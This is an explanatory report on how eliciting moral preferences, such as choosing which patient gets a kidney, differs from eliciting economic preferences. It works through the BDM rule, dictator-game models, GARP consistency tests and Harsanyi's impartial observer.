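# Why eliciting moral preferences differs from eliciting economic or self-interested preferences

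## What preference elicitation is and what it assumes

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people to choose, rank or price options and inferring from their answers what they prefer. Economists use it to estimate demand, health researchers to fit care to patients, and software firms to decide what to recommend. In most of this work the result affects the person who answers, who pays for the product, takes the medicine or watches the film. Over the past decade researchers have applied the same methods to moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a scarce organ, where the result affects somebody else. Their aim is often practical. If a hospital wants a decision aid (a tool that recommends or ranks options) to reflect the values of the people the tool affects, it has to find out what those values are, and a survey seems like the obvious way to do that.

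The standard techniques for eliciting preferences were developed to study people's choices for themselves. Some of the conditions that make them work there may be missing when the choice concerns harm to others, so it is less obvious how much of the method applies to moral preferences. We begin with a case in which the techniques work fairly well.

### Pricing a mug

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a visitor to her laboratory values a coffee mug. If she asks, a visitor who thinks the answer will influence the price has a reason to name a low figure. If she offers the mug at a fixed price, the visitor has no reason to understate its value, but she learns little. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) point out in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* that a person who buys at $2 might have been willing to pay $2.01 or $20.

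Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that avoids both problems in 1964, and economists call it the BDM rule after them. The visitor states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at that price, which may be well below her bid. If the price is higher, she pays nothing and gets no mug.

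Suppose the mug is worth 8 euros to a visitor. If she bids 10 and the price is 9, she has to pay 9 and loses 1 euro. Had she bid 8, she would not have had to buy it. Underbidding can hurt her too. If she bids 6 and the price is 7, she misses a purchase that would have left her 1 euro better off.

In general, if the mug is worth v to her, she bids b and the price is p, she gains v − p when p is at most b, and nothing otherwise. Her bid determines whether she buys, but not the price she pays. If she bids more than v, the result changes only for prices between v and b, where she buys at a loss. If she bids less than v, the result changes only for prices between b and v, where she misses a gain. A false bid therefore never beats the true one at any price. Berry and colleagues say that the true bid is best whatever the price, on the condition that people maximise expected utility, meaning that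 they value a gamble by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability.

The visitor therefore does best by bidding honestly, but a slightly dishonest bid costs little. If every price between 0 and 12 euros is equally likely, a bid of b costs the visitor on average (b − v)²/24 euros compared with an honest bid of v. When v is 8 euros, the average loss is about 17 cents for a bid of 10 and 4 cents for a bid of 9.

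The price also has to stay secret until she has bid. Berry and colleagues trace the idea back to Goethe, who in 1797 invited a publisher to bid for a poem against a price in a sealed envelope. Goethe's lawyer told the publisher the price, so Goethe never found out how much the publisher would have paid.

Many people find it hard to name a maximum price, so researchers often break the question into steps. On a price list, the respondent answers yes or no to each price in a column. The researcher then picks one row at random and carries out the respondent's answer in that row. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, treat the list as a modified format for the BDM rule, because the random draw serves the same purpose in both. If the list rose in steps of 50 cents, our visitor would say yes up to 8.00 euros and no from 8.50 upwards. The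 researcher gets an interval instead of an exact figure, and sometimes she gets inconsistent answers, as when a respondent refuses to buy at 3 euros but agrees at 5. Jack and colleagues cite a survey of price-list studies in which 17.1% of observations contained inconsistencies.

The best-known use of such a list is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave mugs to 30 of 59 students, chosen at random, and asked the owners at which prices they would sell and the others at which prices they would buy, from $0 to $9.50 in steps of 50 cents. They explained on the form that no answer could affect the price, and that it was in the students' interest to give their true preferences. The students evidently understood the rule, because when they had earlier traded tokens to which the experimenters assigned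 a cash value, they behaved almost exactly as theory predicts, with 13 exchanges in the first round against an expected 14. With the mugs, the median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

Kahneman and colleagues assigned the mugs at random, so a difference in tastes is unlikely to explain why owners valued them more than non-owners did. They concluded that owning a thing raises the value people put on it, which they call the endowment effect. A respondent with good reason to tell the truth can still give an answer that depends on her position, such as whether she already owns the item.

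Other results also count against treating the economic case as a clean benchmark. When Berry and colleagues used the BDM rule to price water filters in villages in northern Ghana, more people accepted a plain take-it-or-leave-it offer than the BDM bids predicted, and the researchers could not establish why. Answers also shift with the range of prices in the draw, though in theory they should not. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* refers to a growing body of experiments with that finding. Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026), in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, reported that a higher top price in the draw raised the average sum participants demanded for an item, even though the experimenters had fixed its value to them. Because that value was fixed, however, the researchers could measure how far participants' answers were from the correct one.

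### Two patients and one kidney

A respondent may also face a choice in which they have nothing to gain, such as which of two patients should get the only kidney available for transplant. Both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A is likely to be able to work 10 hours a week after the operation, has 3 elderly dependents and has waited 5 years. Patient B could work 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited 1 year.

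A question that shows two cases and asks which to choose is a pairwise comparison. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used this one in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They gave each participant 60 such pairs in a session and repeated some of them over as many as ten sessions to see whether the answers changed. They count the choices as moral partly because the patients could be harmed, and partly because people often consider the features shown morally relevant. The wording also matters, because participants had to say who *should* get the kidney rather than whom they would give it to.

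This report uses the definition of a moral preference that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) give in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They define it as a person's view of the right thing to do when the action could seriously harm others, and not (or not only) herself. They contrast it with self-interested, economic or material preferences, where a person picks whatever has the highest utility for her. They add that moral preferences "are intended to be impartial" and fair, but a person can intend to be impartial and fail. For example, someone whose brother has spent years on the waiting list may try hard to be impartial about waiting time and not manage it.

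Keswani and colleagues also note that they use the word "preference" more loosely than decision theory does. There it means a ranking of outcomes, whereas they mean a ranking of the actions open to someone in a dilemma. People can rank two actions differently even when the outcome is the same. For example, a surgeon might give B the kidney after a fair lottery or in return for a bribe. The same patient gets the same organ either way, yet almost everyone would rank the two actions differently.

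To turn answers into something a computer can use, researchers look for a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) when the respondent prefers A to B. The function is usually a weighted sum, in which the amount of each patient feature is multiplied by that feature's weight and the results are added to give the patient's score.

People do not always answer the same question in the same way, so researchers commonly add an element of chance with the Bradley-Terry model, which in this form is a logit model. The logarithm of the odds that the respondent picks A equals the difference between the two scores:

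log [P(A) / P(B)] = u(A) − u(B)

or, solved for the probability,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. As the gap between the scores widens, the higher-scoring option's chance approaches 100%. The example below applies invented weights to the kidney case.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight per unit | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
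| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 | any | 0 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | | +1.3 |

A respondent with these weights picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.3), or about 79% of the time. Years of life gained don't affect this probability, however much she cares about them, because both patients would gain the same number.

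The weights also commit her to specific trade-offs. One dependent counts as much as 15 weekly work hours, and a year of waiting counts as much as 10 hours. If nothing else changed, B would need 95 weekly work hours instead of 30 to match A, or 7.5 years of waiting instead of 1.

In a real study, the researcher starts with the answers and searches for the weights that make them most likely. If the respondent picks A, the researcher learns only that three dependents and four more years of waiting probably outweigh 20 hours of work for her, and countless sets of weights fit that. This is why the questionnaires are long, and why researchers are interested in active learning, which means choosing each new question based on earlier answers so as to learn the most from it. Once researchers have the weights, they can predict choices between patients the respondent never saw, or build the weights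 into an allocation system. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) did the latter in simulations of a kidney exchange.

A respondent can have a utility function without being a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce. The function represents how she ranks the options, whatever moral theory lies behind her ranking. Keswani and colleagues point out that the same setup can represent people who care about patients' past misbehaviour, and Boerstler and colleagues included past serious crimes among the features in one of their two studies. If a respondent thinks that criminals deserve a kidney less, crimes get a negative weight and the calculation is otherwise the same.

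Doubling all the weights in the table does not change the rates of exchange, but it increases the gap to 2.6, so the respondent now picks A about 93% of the time. Large weights may therefore mean only that a person answers very consistently, not that she cares more.

### Five assumptions

In both the mug and the kidney cases, a person chooses between options and a researcher infers a number for each option. But the assumptions behind this inference are reasonable, or at least testable, for the mug and open to doubt for the kidney.

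1. The chooser bears the result. The visitor ends up with the mug or with her money, so it is natural to read her choice as a judgement of what is better for her. The respondent in the kidney survey ends up with neither patient's fate. She might answer as an onlooker, or by imagining herself as patient A, or by asking what she would want if she could turn out to be either of them. The survey form does not fix which of these she does, and they could lead to different answers.

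2. The researcher can make truth pay. Under the BDM rule a false bid can cost the visitor money, because one of her answers may turn into a real purchase. The patients in the survey are fictional and nobody receives a kidney. A respondent who shades her answers to look kind, or to push a future policy her way, loses nothing by it.

3. Considerations trade at fixed, additive rates. In a weighted sum a third dependent adds as much as the first, whatever else is true of the patient. Keswani and colleagues call this additive independence and give examples of people who would break it, such as a respondent for whom dependents matter more when the patient is young. Others might give the kidney to whoever has waited longest and look at the rest only to break a tie. And some may hold that a patient's capacity for work should not count at all, at any rate of exchange.

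4. Answers are stable. The model has room for occasional slips, but it treats the weights behind them as constant. Researchers usually put a moral survey to each person once, and Boerstler and colleagues observe that this is reasonable only if she would give the same answers later, other things being equal. Most people have bought a cup before. Very few have ever had to allocate a kidney, and a respondent may still be working out what she thinks while she answers.

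5. Researchers can sum different people's answers. With mugs they count how many people would buy at each price, and the result is a demand curve in euros. Moral scores have no common currency of that kind. Suppose the respondent in the table favours A by 1.3 and another respondent favours B by 0.5. Add the two and A wins by 0.8. Now triple all of the other respondent's weights, which may mean only that she answers more consistently. She favours B by 1.5, and B wins by 0.2, although neither person has changed her mind about what matters.

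## The view that moral preferences are ordinary preferences about other people

A defender of the standard methods could accept that choosing between two patients is harder than pricing a mug but deny that it is a different kind of task. A utility function can give weight to outcomes for other people, such as a stranger's income or a patient's remaining years of life, and self-interest is the special case in which those weights are all zero. If people's choices about others follow such a function, a researcher can work out the weights as she would for a consumer product, by varying what happens to those others and observing how the choices change.

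Economists study this idea as social preferences, which give weight to other people's payoffs as well as one's own. Fehr and Charness (2024) describe a large and growing literature on them. Researchers often use the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger who has no say. A purely self-interested person would keep everything, but many people give some away.

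### Dividing 10 euros

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. For two people, their utility function is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The chooser's own payoff is x and the other person's is y. The first term is her money. The second applies only when she has less than the other person, and it subtracts the gap multiplied by α, which measures how much she minds being behind. The third applies only when she has more, and it subtracts the gap multiplied by β, which measures how much she minds being ahead.

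Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β below 1, since a person with a β of 1 would throw away a euro just to shrink her lead by a euro. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would pay a euro to make the other person 1.25 euros poorer.

Suppose the chooser has 10 euros and gives away g, which is at most 5. She keeps 10 − g and has 10 − 2g more than the recipient, so her utility is (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g). Each euro she gives lowers her utility by 1 but also narrows the gap by two euros, which raises it by 2β. Giving therefore raises her utility overall if β is above 0.5.

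| Gives | Keeps | Lead | Utility if β = 0.6 | Utility if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.50 | 7.50 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With a weight of 0.6 she gives half, and with 0.4 she keeps everything. She would not give more than half in either case, because she would then lose money and also have less than the other person.

Fehr and Schmidt cite a dictator experiment in which about 20% of subjects gave nothing, 20% gave half and the other 60% gave something in between. They concede that such data clearly refute the prediction that people either keep everything or give half. They address this by assuming that each extra euro of her lead over the other person bothers the chooser more than the one before. If her loss is 0.05 times the square of the lead, for example, she does best by giving 2.50 euros.

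They took their weights from a different game, the ultimatum game, where the other person can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. From the offers people typically make, they assigned a β of 0.6 to 40% of the population, 0.25 to 30% and zero to the rest. They then checked whether the same mix of people explained behaviour in markets and contributions to a common fund, and found that it roughly did. A researcher who infers weights from one set of kidney choices to predict another does much the same thing.

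Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, objected in 2002 that many of the earlier games gave people no way of departing from self-interest except by reducing inequality. They suggested that people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off:

V = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · [δ · lowest payoff + (1 − δ) · total payoff]

The weight λ measures how much the chooser cares about everyone's welfare relative to her own payoff. The weight δ divides that concern between the worst-off person's payoff and the total payoff. She is selfish if λ is 0, but if λ is 1 she gives her own payoff no special importance and δ alone determines what she does.

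One of Charness and Rabin's games distinguishes a concern for the total and the worst-off from inequality aversion. The chooser can take 400 units for each player, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. Someone who dislikes inequality has no reason to take the second option, since it leaves her with 25 fewer units and puts her behind. Yet 48% of choosers in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley took it. Across the seven two-person dictator games, Charness and Rabin found that 97% of choices were compatible with a concern for the total and the worst-off, against 75% for inequality aversion. Some of that difference arises because their theory more often permits either option. But in the cases where a theory allowed only one choice, theirs was right 87% of the time and inequality aversion 46%.

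Both theories put other people's payoffs into a utility function, so a defender of the general view doesn't have to choose between them. But the view does require people's giving to be consistent enough for some utility function to describe it.

### Is giving consistent?

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested this view without assuming a particular utility function. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, and varied how much a token was worth to each. In one question a token was worth 1 point if the student kept it and 2 if she passed it on, and in another these values were reversed. Most students answered eight such questions and the rest answered eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters picked one decision at random to carry out, so an insincere answer could cost money.

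Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth 2 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to another person if she passes it. She keeps 10 and passes 50, which leaves her with 20 points and the other person with 50. She could have had 50 points for herself and 20 for the other person, with tokens to spare, so she evidently prefers the division she chose. In the next question, each token is worth 1 point to her or 2 to the other person. Now she keeps 50 and passes 10, which produces the division she turned down before, even though her earlier choice is still available. She gives more when each point for the other person requires giving up 2 of her own than when it requires giving up only half a point. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce this pair of choices.

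The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind. If a person's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she prefers one division to another, GARP requires that she never choose the second when she could have had the first with something left over. Economists had already proved that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have generated them.

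Only 18 of the 176 students broke this axiom or one of two stricter versions of it. For 14 of the 18, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP. Andreoni and Miller judged three students to be seriously inconsistent, so a utility function can describe the behaviour of over 98% of the students. The test was reasonably hard to pass by luck. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, 78% broke the axioms when given eight budgets and 95% when given eleven.

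Passing GARP counts in favour of the view because economists use GARP to decide whether someone's shopping reflects stable preferences. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) credits it with establishing that giving responds to price and endowment much as purchases do. Giving even looks more consistent than some shopping. Andreoni and Miller mention an earlier study in which 95% of subjects violated GARP when choosing among eight consumer goods, although dividing money between two people is a simpler task.

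The 98% figure includes 40 students who kept every token and so could not have contradicted themselves. Without them, 3 of 136 were seriously inconsistent, which is still about 2%. The axioms cannot show whether a student's ranking is a moral one. The 40 selfish students satisfy them, as do the 25 who always equalised the payoffs and the 11 who always gave the tokens to whoever would get more out of them.

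Later experiments have been less favourable to this view. Capraro, Halpern and Perc, in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe a 2007 study by John List in which the dictator started with $10 and the other person with $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, most often $2.50. List then let other dictators also take $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing. Some people who would normally give $2.50 seem to have felt able to give nothing once a worse option was available.

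This is hard to explain with a theory in which only payoffs matter, because the payoffs from giving $2.50 or nothing were the same in both versions. It also conflicts with the contraction axiom, which requires a person who picks an option from a long menu to pick it again from a shorter menu that still contains it. Someone who orders fish when the restaurant has fish, beef and soup should not switch to beef because the soup has run out. In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, Cox, List and colleagues (2016) tested this axiom more stringently with more than 325 dictators and found that their sharing choices violated it. Andreoni and Miller could not have detected the problem, since none of their budgets allowed taking.

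Cox and colleagues responded by adding moral reference points to the standard model, so that the available options affect how a person judges each division. This keeps the utility function but makes elicitation harder. A hospital that learns its weights from choices between pairs of patients wants to apply them to a waiting list of hundreds. If the choice between two patients can depend on who else is on the list, the weights may not carry over. Capraro and colleagues conclude, more radically, that no function of payoffs alone can describe the whole range of human behaviour in such games. A rival view of moral preferences therefore adds a term for the act itself.

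### A chooser with nothing at stake

The main objection to treating moral preferences in this way is that most of these experiments measure how much of her own money a person will give up, and the respondent in the kidney survey has no payoff to give up. The inequality-aversion function does not help explain her choice. If years of life gained count as payoffs, she gains none, and whichever patient she picks, one person ends up 25 years ahead of her while the other stays level. Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps over everyone else, so her loss is α × 25/2 in either case, and the function implies that she is indifferent, whatever her α. They say explicitly that the people in their model compare others with themselves and do not mind inequality among the others.

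A weight estimated from sacrifice is also hard to interpret, because it mixes a person's opinion of what is right with her willingness to pay for it. A dictator who keeps all 10 euros may think she is entitled to them, or she may believe she ought to share them but want the money more. The researcher would record a β below 0.5 in both cases.

The defender can reply that the missing payoff makes moral preferences easier to elicit, because the chooser's own money cannot distort her answer, and that the same method can estimate the weights she puts on the other people. Charness and Rabin ran two small games in which a third player chose how much two others would receive. Her own payoff was the same either way, and the experimenters kept it secret to discourage her from comparing it with the other players' payoffs. Of 24 choosers, 46% preferred 400 each to a split of 750 and 375. Of another 22,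 82% preferred 400 each to a split of 1,200 and nothing.

These choices limit the possible values of δ if we assume that people considered only the other two players' payoffs and made no mistakes. Moving from 400 each to 750 and 375 lowers the worse-off player's payoff by 25 and raises the total by 325. A chooser rejects that move if 25δ is greater than 325(1 − δ), or if δ is above about 0.93. Moving from 400 each to 1,200 and 0 lowers the worse-off player's payoff by 400 and raises the total by 400, so a chooser rejects it if δ is above 0.5. Under these assumptions, a little under half of the first group gave the worst-off almost complete priority, and about four-fifths of the second gave them more weight than the total.

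In the kidney survey, researchers do the same with dependents and years of waiting in place of money. This is a fair reply, but it has two problems. First, in a dictator game the chooser's own money gives the weights a common unit, so anyone with a β of 0.6 bears a loss worth 60 cents for each euro they are ahead. Respondents to the kidney survey have no money of their own at stake, so the researcher learns only how the features compare with one another. This is one reason it is hard to add up different people's kidney scores. Second, some of the features are not outcomes. Patient A will have waited five years whether or not he gets the kidney. If the function may include a patient's history as well as his prospects, the claim that moral preferences concern other people's outcomes becomes the weaker claim that some function can represent moral preferences.

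### Predictions on the four disputed points

If moral preferences are ordinary preferences about other people, a person should weigh others' payoffs the same way whatever standpoint she answers from. Having a stake in the result should only add her own payoff to the calculation. The games in Barcelona and Berkeley offer a rough check. When choosers would lose 25 units by picking the larger total, 52% and 50% chose 400 each, and when they had nothing to lose, 46% did. Charness and Rabin infer that many of the choosers with a stake were also acting on disinterested motives. The groups were small, though, and similar percentages could still reflect different reasons.

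The view does not require people to trade one consideration for another at a fixed rate, as the weighted sum that researchers usually fit to kidney choices does. The rate may change with the amounts. The students who always equalised payoffs would not accept any loss to the poorer person for a gain to the richer one, yet they passed the consistency test. It would count against the view if people making moral choices often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, or if they refused to rank the options.

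On this view, a respondent should need the same incentive to answer truthfully as a buyer does, which is a chance that her answer will take effect. Dictator experiments provide this by paying out a randomly chosen decision. The incentive may well matter, because when Charness and Rabin asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in hypothetical games, some of the answers suggested a stronger dislike of inequality than the choices people made for money.

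Moral answers should also be about as stable as answers about consumer goods, provided the person understands the question and her circumstances have not changed. The consistency that Andreoni and Miller found is encouraging, but each student made all her choices in a single session, usually less than an hour long, so the experiment did not test whether she would divide the tokens the same way a month later.

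## The view that people hold a personal ranking and an impartial one

A landlord may oppose rent control because it would cost him money and yet believe, when he sets his own interests aside, that the city should have it. A researcher who fits a single utility function has to treat one of these attitudes as a mistake or blend the two into one set of weights. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, held that a person can have both. In his terms, the landlord's opposition is a subjective preference and his support is an ethical one. His own example is a person who morally disapproves of an unequal income distribution that benefits him but still prefers it, or even fights for it. He called this "morally regrettable but certainly not logically inconceivable".

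Subjective preferences need not be selfish. In a later essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi says that these preferences usually give extra weight to a person's own interests and to those of family and friends. An ethical preference, by definition, gives everybody's interests the same weight. He thought ethical preferences might have little influence on people's everyday behavior, and might guide even their thinking only at the rare moments when they make themselves take an impartial attitude.

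Charness and Rabin's λ, the weight a person puts on everyone's welfare relative to her own payoff, is one way to express the difference. A defender of a single utility function would look for one value of λ per person. On Harsanyi's view, each person has an impartial ranking, in which λ is 1, and a personal ranking, in which λ is lower, and she acts on the personal one more often.

### An equal chance of being anyone

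Suppose a millionaire prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire. Harsanyi says this preference may be very reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. If the man had to choose without knowing which position he would occupy, and had an equal chance of each, selfish considerations could not affect his choice. Harsanyi takes that choice as the model of an impartial one.

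A hypothetical town has three residents, Maria, Jonas and Petra, and two possible policies. The numbers below are utilities, and we assume for now that they can be compared between residents.

| | Maria | Jonas | Petra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maria personally prefers X because it gives her 9 instead of 5. If she had a one-in-three chance of being each resident, she would expect 4 from X and 5 from Y, so she impartially prefers Y. Jonas and Petra prefer Y both personally and impartially.

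In general, if a policy gives n people the utilities U₁ to Uₙ, the observer's expected utility is:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Harsanyi concluded that rational people who judge impartially rank policies by average utility and choose the highest-ranked one, which makes them utilitarians.

Maria doesn't have to forget who she is, but she must try her best to disregard it and imagine having the other residents' tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi, who disliked seafood, remarks that he would misjudge how much a fish lover enjoys fish if he went by his own reaction to it. The economist William Vickrey had proposed a similar observer in 1945, but Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Vickrey's observer doesn't know her income but keeps her own tastes. He thinks this isn't impartial enough to ground a moral judgement, since the observer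 should set aside her own point of view. Anyone who asks survey respondents to imagine being either patient also has to choose whether respondents should keep their own tastes or adopt the patient's. A young runner may imagine life on dialysis as unbearable, while a patient who has lived with it for years does not find it so.

### Tastes, values and commitments

Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* distinguished a person's tastes from his values five years before Harsanyi's article. A person's tastes are his ranking of states of society by his own consumption in each, and his values are his ranking once he also considers his general standards of equity, or perhaps his wish to be richer than his neighbours. Arrow admitted that the distinction is "by no means clear cut", since a person may enjoy his neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as his own, although that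 enjoyment is not reflected in the market.

For Harsanyi, Arrow's values are still subjective preferences. They combine everything a person cares about in one ranking, so Maria's sense of fairness and her own gain both count, and she might still put X first. Harsanyi objected that such a ranking cannot explain how someone could consistently accept a rule for social decisions that conflicts with his own values, because his acceptance must express a different kind of preference. Maria could accept a rule that selects Y because she ranks Y first impartially, even if X comes first among her values.

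Harsanyi and Arrow also treated objectionable preferences differently. Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, and to correct preferences that rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. Arrow thought that formal criteria cannot determine whether a preference should count. He noted that most people would consider a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land relevant to policy and his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa irrelevant, but that some would say the reverse. Deciding which preferences to include is itself a value judgement, so a researcher who wants an impartial ranking has to make some moral decisions before combining people's preferences.

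Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists expect one preference ordering to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He contrasted two departures from self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's suffering makes her own life worse and she wants to relieve it. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks right even though another option would leave her better off.

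Suppose two women each give 20 euros to a hospital. One gives out of sympathy, because the thought of its patients upsets her and giving makes her feel better. The other would have been happier spending the money on dinner, but gives out of commitment, because she thinks she ought to. A researcher who sees only the donations cannot distinguish the two motives. Sympathy fits easily into an ordinary utility function, since the patients' welfare contributes to the giver's own, but commitment is harder to include because the giver's choice no longer shows what is best for her.

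*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reports that Sen thought Harsanyi's two rankings were an advance, but noted that they give a person no basis for choosing when they conflict, as Maria's do. He suggested that people also rank their rankings. Maria might think it best to act on her impartial ranking, less good to act on a compromise that favours her a little, and worst to act on her personal ranking, even if she usually does. A researcher could not learn this by asking her to choose between X and Y, but would have to ask which ranking she wants the town to use. A hospital planning a decision aid needs to know something similar.

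### What a single answer can show

Suppose a researcher asks Maria whether she prefers X or Y, without telling her which standpoint to take, and she says X. The researcher cannot see the utilities in the table, and so cannot tell whether she answered for herself or impartially. She may have answered impartially in the belief that X is worth 4 to Jonas and 4 to Petra, instead of 1 and 2. X would then average about 5.7 and be the better policy. If Jonas says Y, the researcher learns even less about his standpoint, because Y comes first in both of his rankings.

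Another question might separate the two rankings. If a policy gave Maria 1 and Jonas 9 but otherwise resembled X, the average would still be 4. Maria should then be indifferent between the two policies when she ranks them impartially, but she would strongly prefer X for herself. Experiments that vary a respondent's position in the same dilemma use this idea.

The respondent in the kidney survey is not one of the two patients, but she may still answer from her personal ranking. Personal preferences in Harsanyi's sense extend to family and friends, so if she had a brother on the waiting list, they would include her partiality toward him.

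Incentives like those in the BDM rule can also backfire if people have two rankings. If a researcher promised to carry out Maria's choice, she would gain 4 units of utility by naming X. The incentive would help the researcher learn what Maria wants for herself, but it would give Maria a reason to conceal what she thinks is fair.

Maria's answers may also vary when neither ranking has changed. If she answers impartially seven times out of ten and for herself the other three, she picks Y 70% of the time. A researcher who fits a logit model would put Y's score about 0.85 above X's and conclude that she mildly prefers Y, even though she firmly prefers Y impartially and firmly prefers X for herself.

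### Does fairness depend on a taste for risk?

Harsanyi's observer treats a distribution as a gamble, and people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose policy Z gives one resident 16 units of well-being and the other two 1 each, while Y still gives everyone 5. A risk-neutral observer expects 6 units from Z and prefers it. A more cautious observer, whose utility might be the square root of well-being, has an expected utility of (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2 from Z and about 2.24 from Y, so she prefers Y. The two observers could agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about which policy is right.

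Harsanyi used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, or how much people value outcomes, from the gambles they accept. If someone is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between those of the other two. John Rawls and other critics objected that such numbers only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

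Harsanyi replied that people's gambles show how much the prizes matter to them. He imagines a man who pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. At those odds, the purchase makes sense only if winning matters to him roughly 1,000 times as much as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car and can easily spare the $5. Similarly, Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving high social priority to the education of someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university.

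This argument is persuasive where people take risks because they need something. But two people might want an education equally and take different risks to get it because one is braver. Sen objected that utility in Harsanyi's sense need not rise in proportion to well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, agree that Harsanyi needs a further assumption to connect the two. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, the same gain in well-being adds more utility when it goes to someone badly off, so maximising the sum of utilities no longer maximises the sum of well-being.

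Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss this in connection with a companion theorem of Harsanyi's and find the link between risk and inequality significant in itself. The theorem supports utilitarianism if it is right to be neutral about risks to well-being, but it supports giving priority to the worse off if it is right to avoid such risks.

They also describe a possible defence, which draws on the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume. Well-being may be similar, because we can say which life is better but have no obvious way to say by how much. If we use gambles to define the amounts, utility and well-being cannot differ.

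Even if that works, Maria's gamble differs from a distribution because the person who may lose is also the person who may win. Under Z, one resident gets 16 while two others are left with 1. Sen and Williams object more generally that adding up utilities overlooks the separateness of individuals. A researcher could test how much this matters by asking about Z and Y twice, once as a lottery over the respondent's own position and once as a choice for three strangers. If the respondent accepts the risk for herself but refuses to impose Z on the strangers, the lottery question has not captured her view of what is fair.

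The equal odds are also an assumption. Mongin notes that Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and from ignorance to equal chances, and that neither step is logically compelling. An observer who gave herself a one-half chance of being Maria and a one-quarter chance of being each of the others would expect 5.25 from X and prefer it to Y. This is a bigger problem for Harsanyi's argument than for a survey, because a researcher can state the odds in the question. But then she has chosen equal odds because she thinks everyone should count equally, which is a moral premise that doesn't follow from ignorance.

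### Must impartial people agree?

Harsanyi expected people who judge impartially to reach the same ranking if they agree on the facts, including how much each outcome matters to each person. If he is right, a researcher could in principle learn the impartial ranking from one well-informed respondent, and would need other respondents only to correct for mistakes and partiality.

Mongin reconstructed the argument and found that it requires the observer to follow expected utility theory, assume she has an equal chance of being anyone, and accept each person's own preferences when she imagines being that person. For all observers to reach the same moral ranking, they must also agree on comparisons between people, such as whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poor with modest ones.

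Mongin doubts that people's impartial rankings must agree, and adapts a fable by La Fontaine to show why. A banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, who would rather be rich and worried like the banker. They prefer different lives even though each fully understands what the other's life involves and neither favours his own position.

This can change which policy an observer chooses. If she takes X to be worth 9, 1 and 2 to the residents, she prefers Y, but if she takes it to be worth 9, 4 and 4, she prefers X. With either set of numbers, she accepts that Maria wants X and that Jonas and Petra want Y, so the residents' preferences alone cannot determine which policy she chooses.

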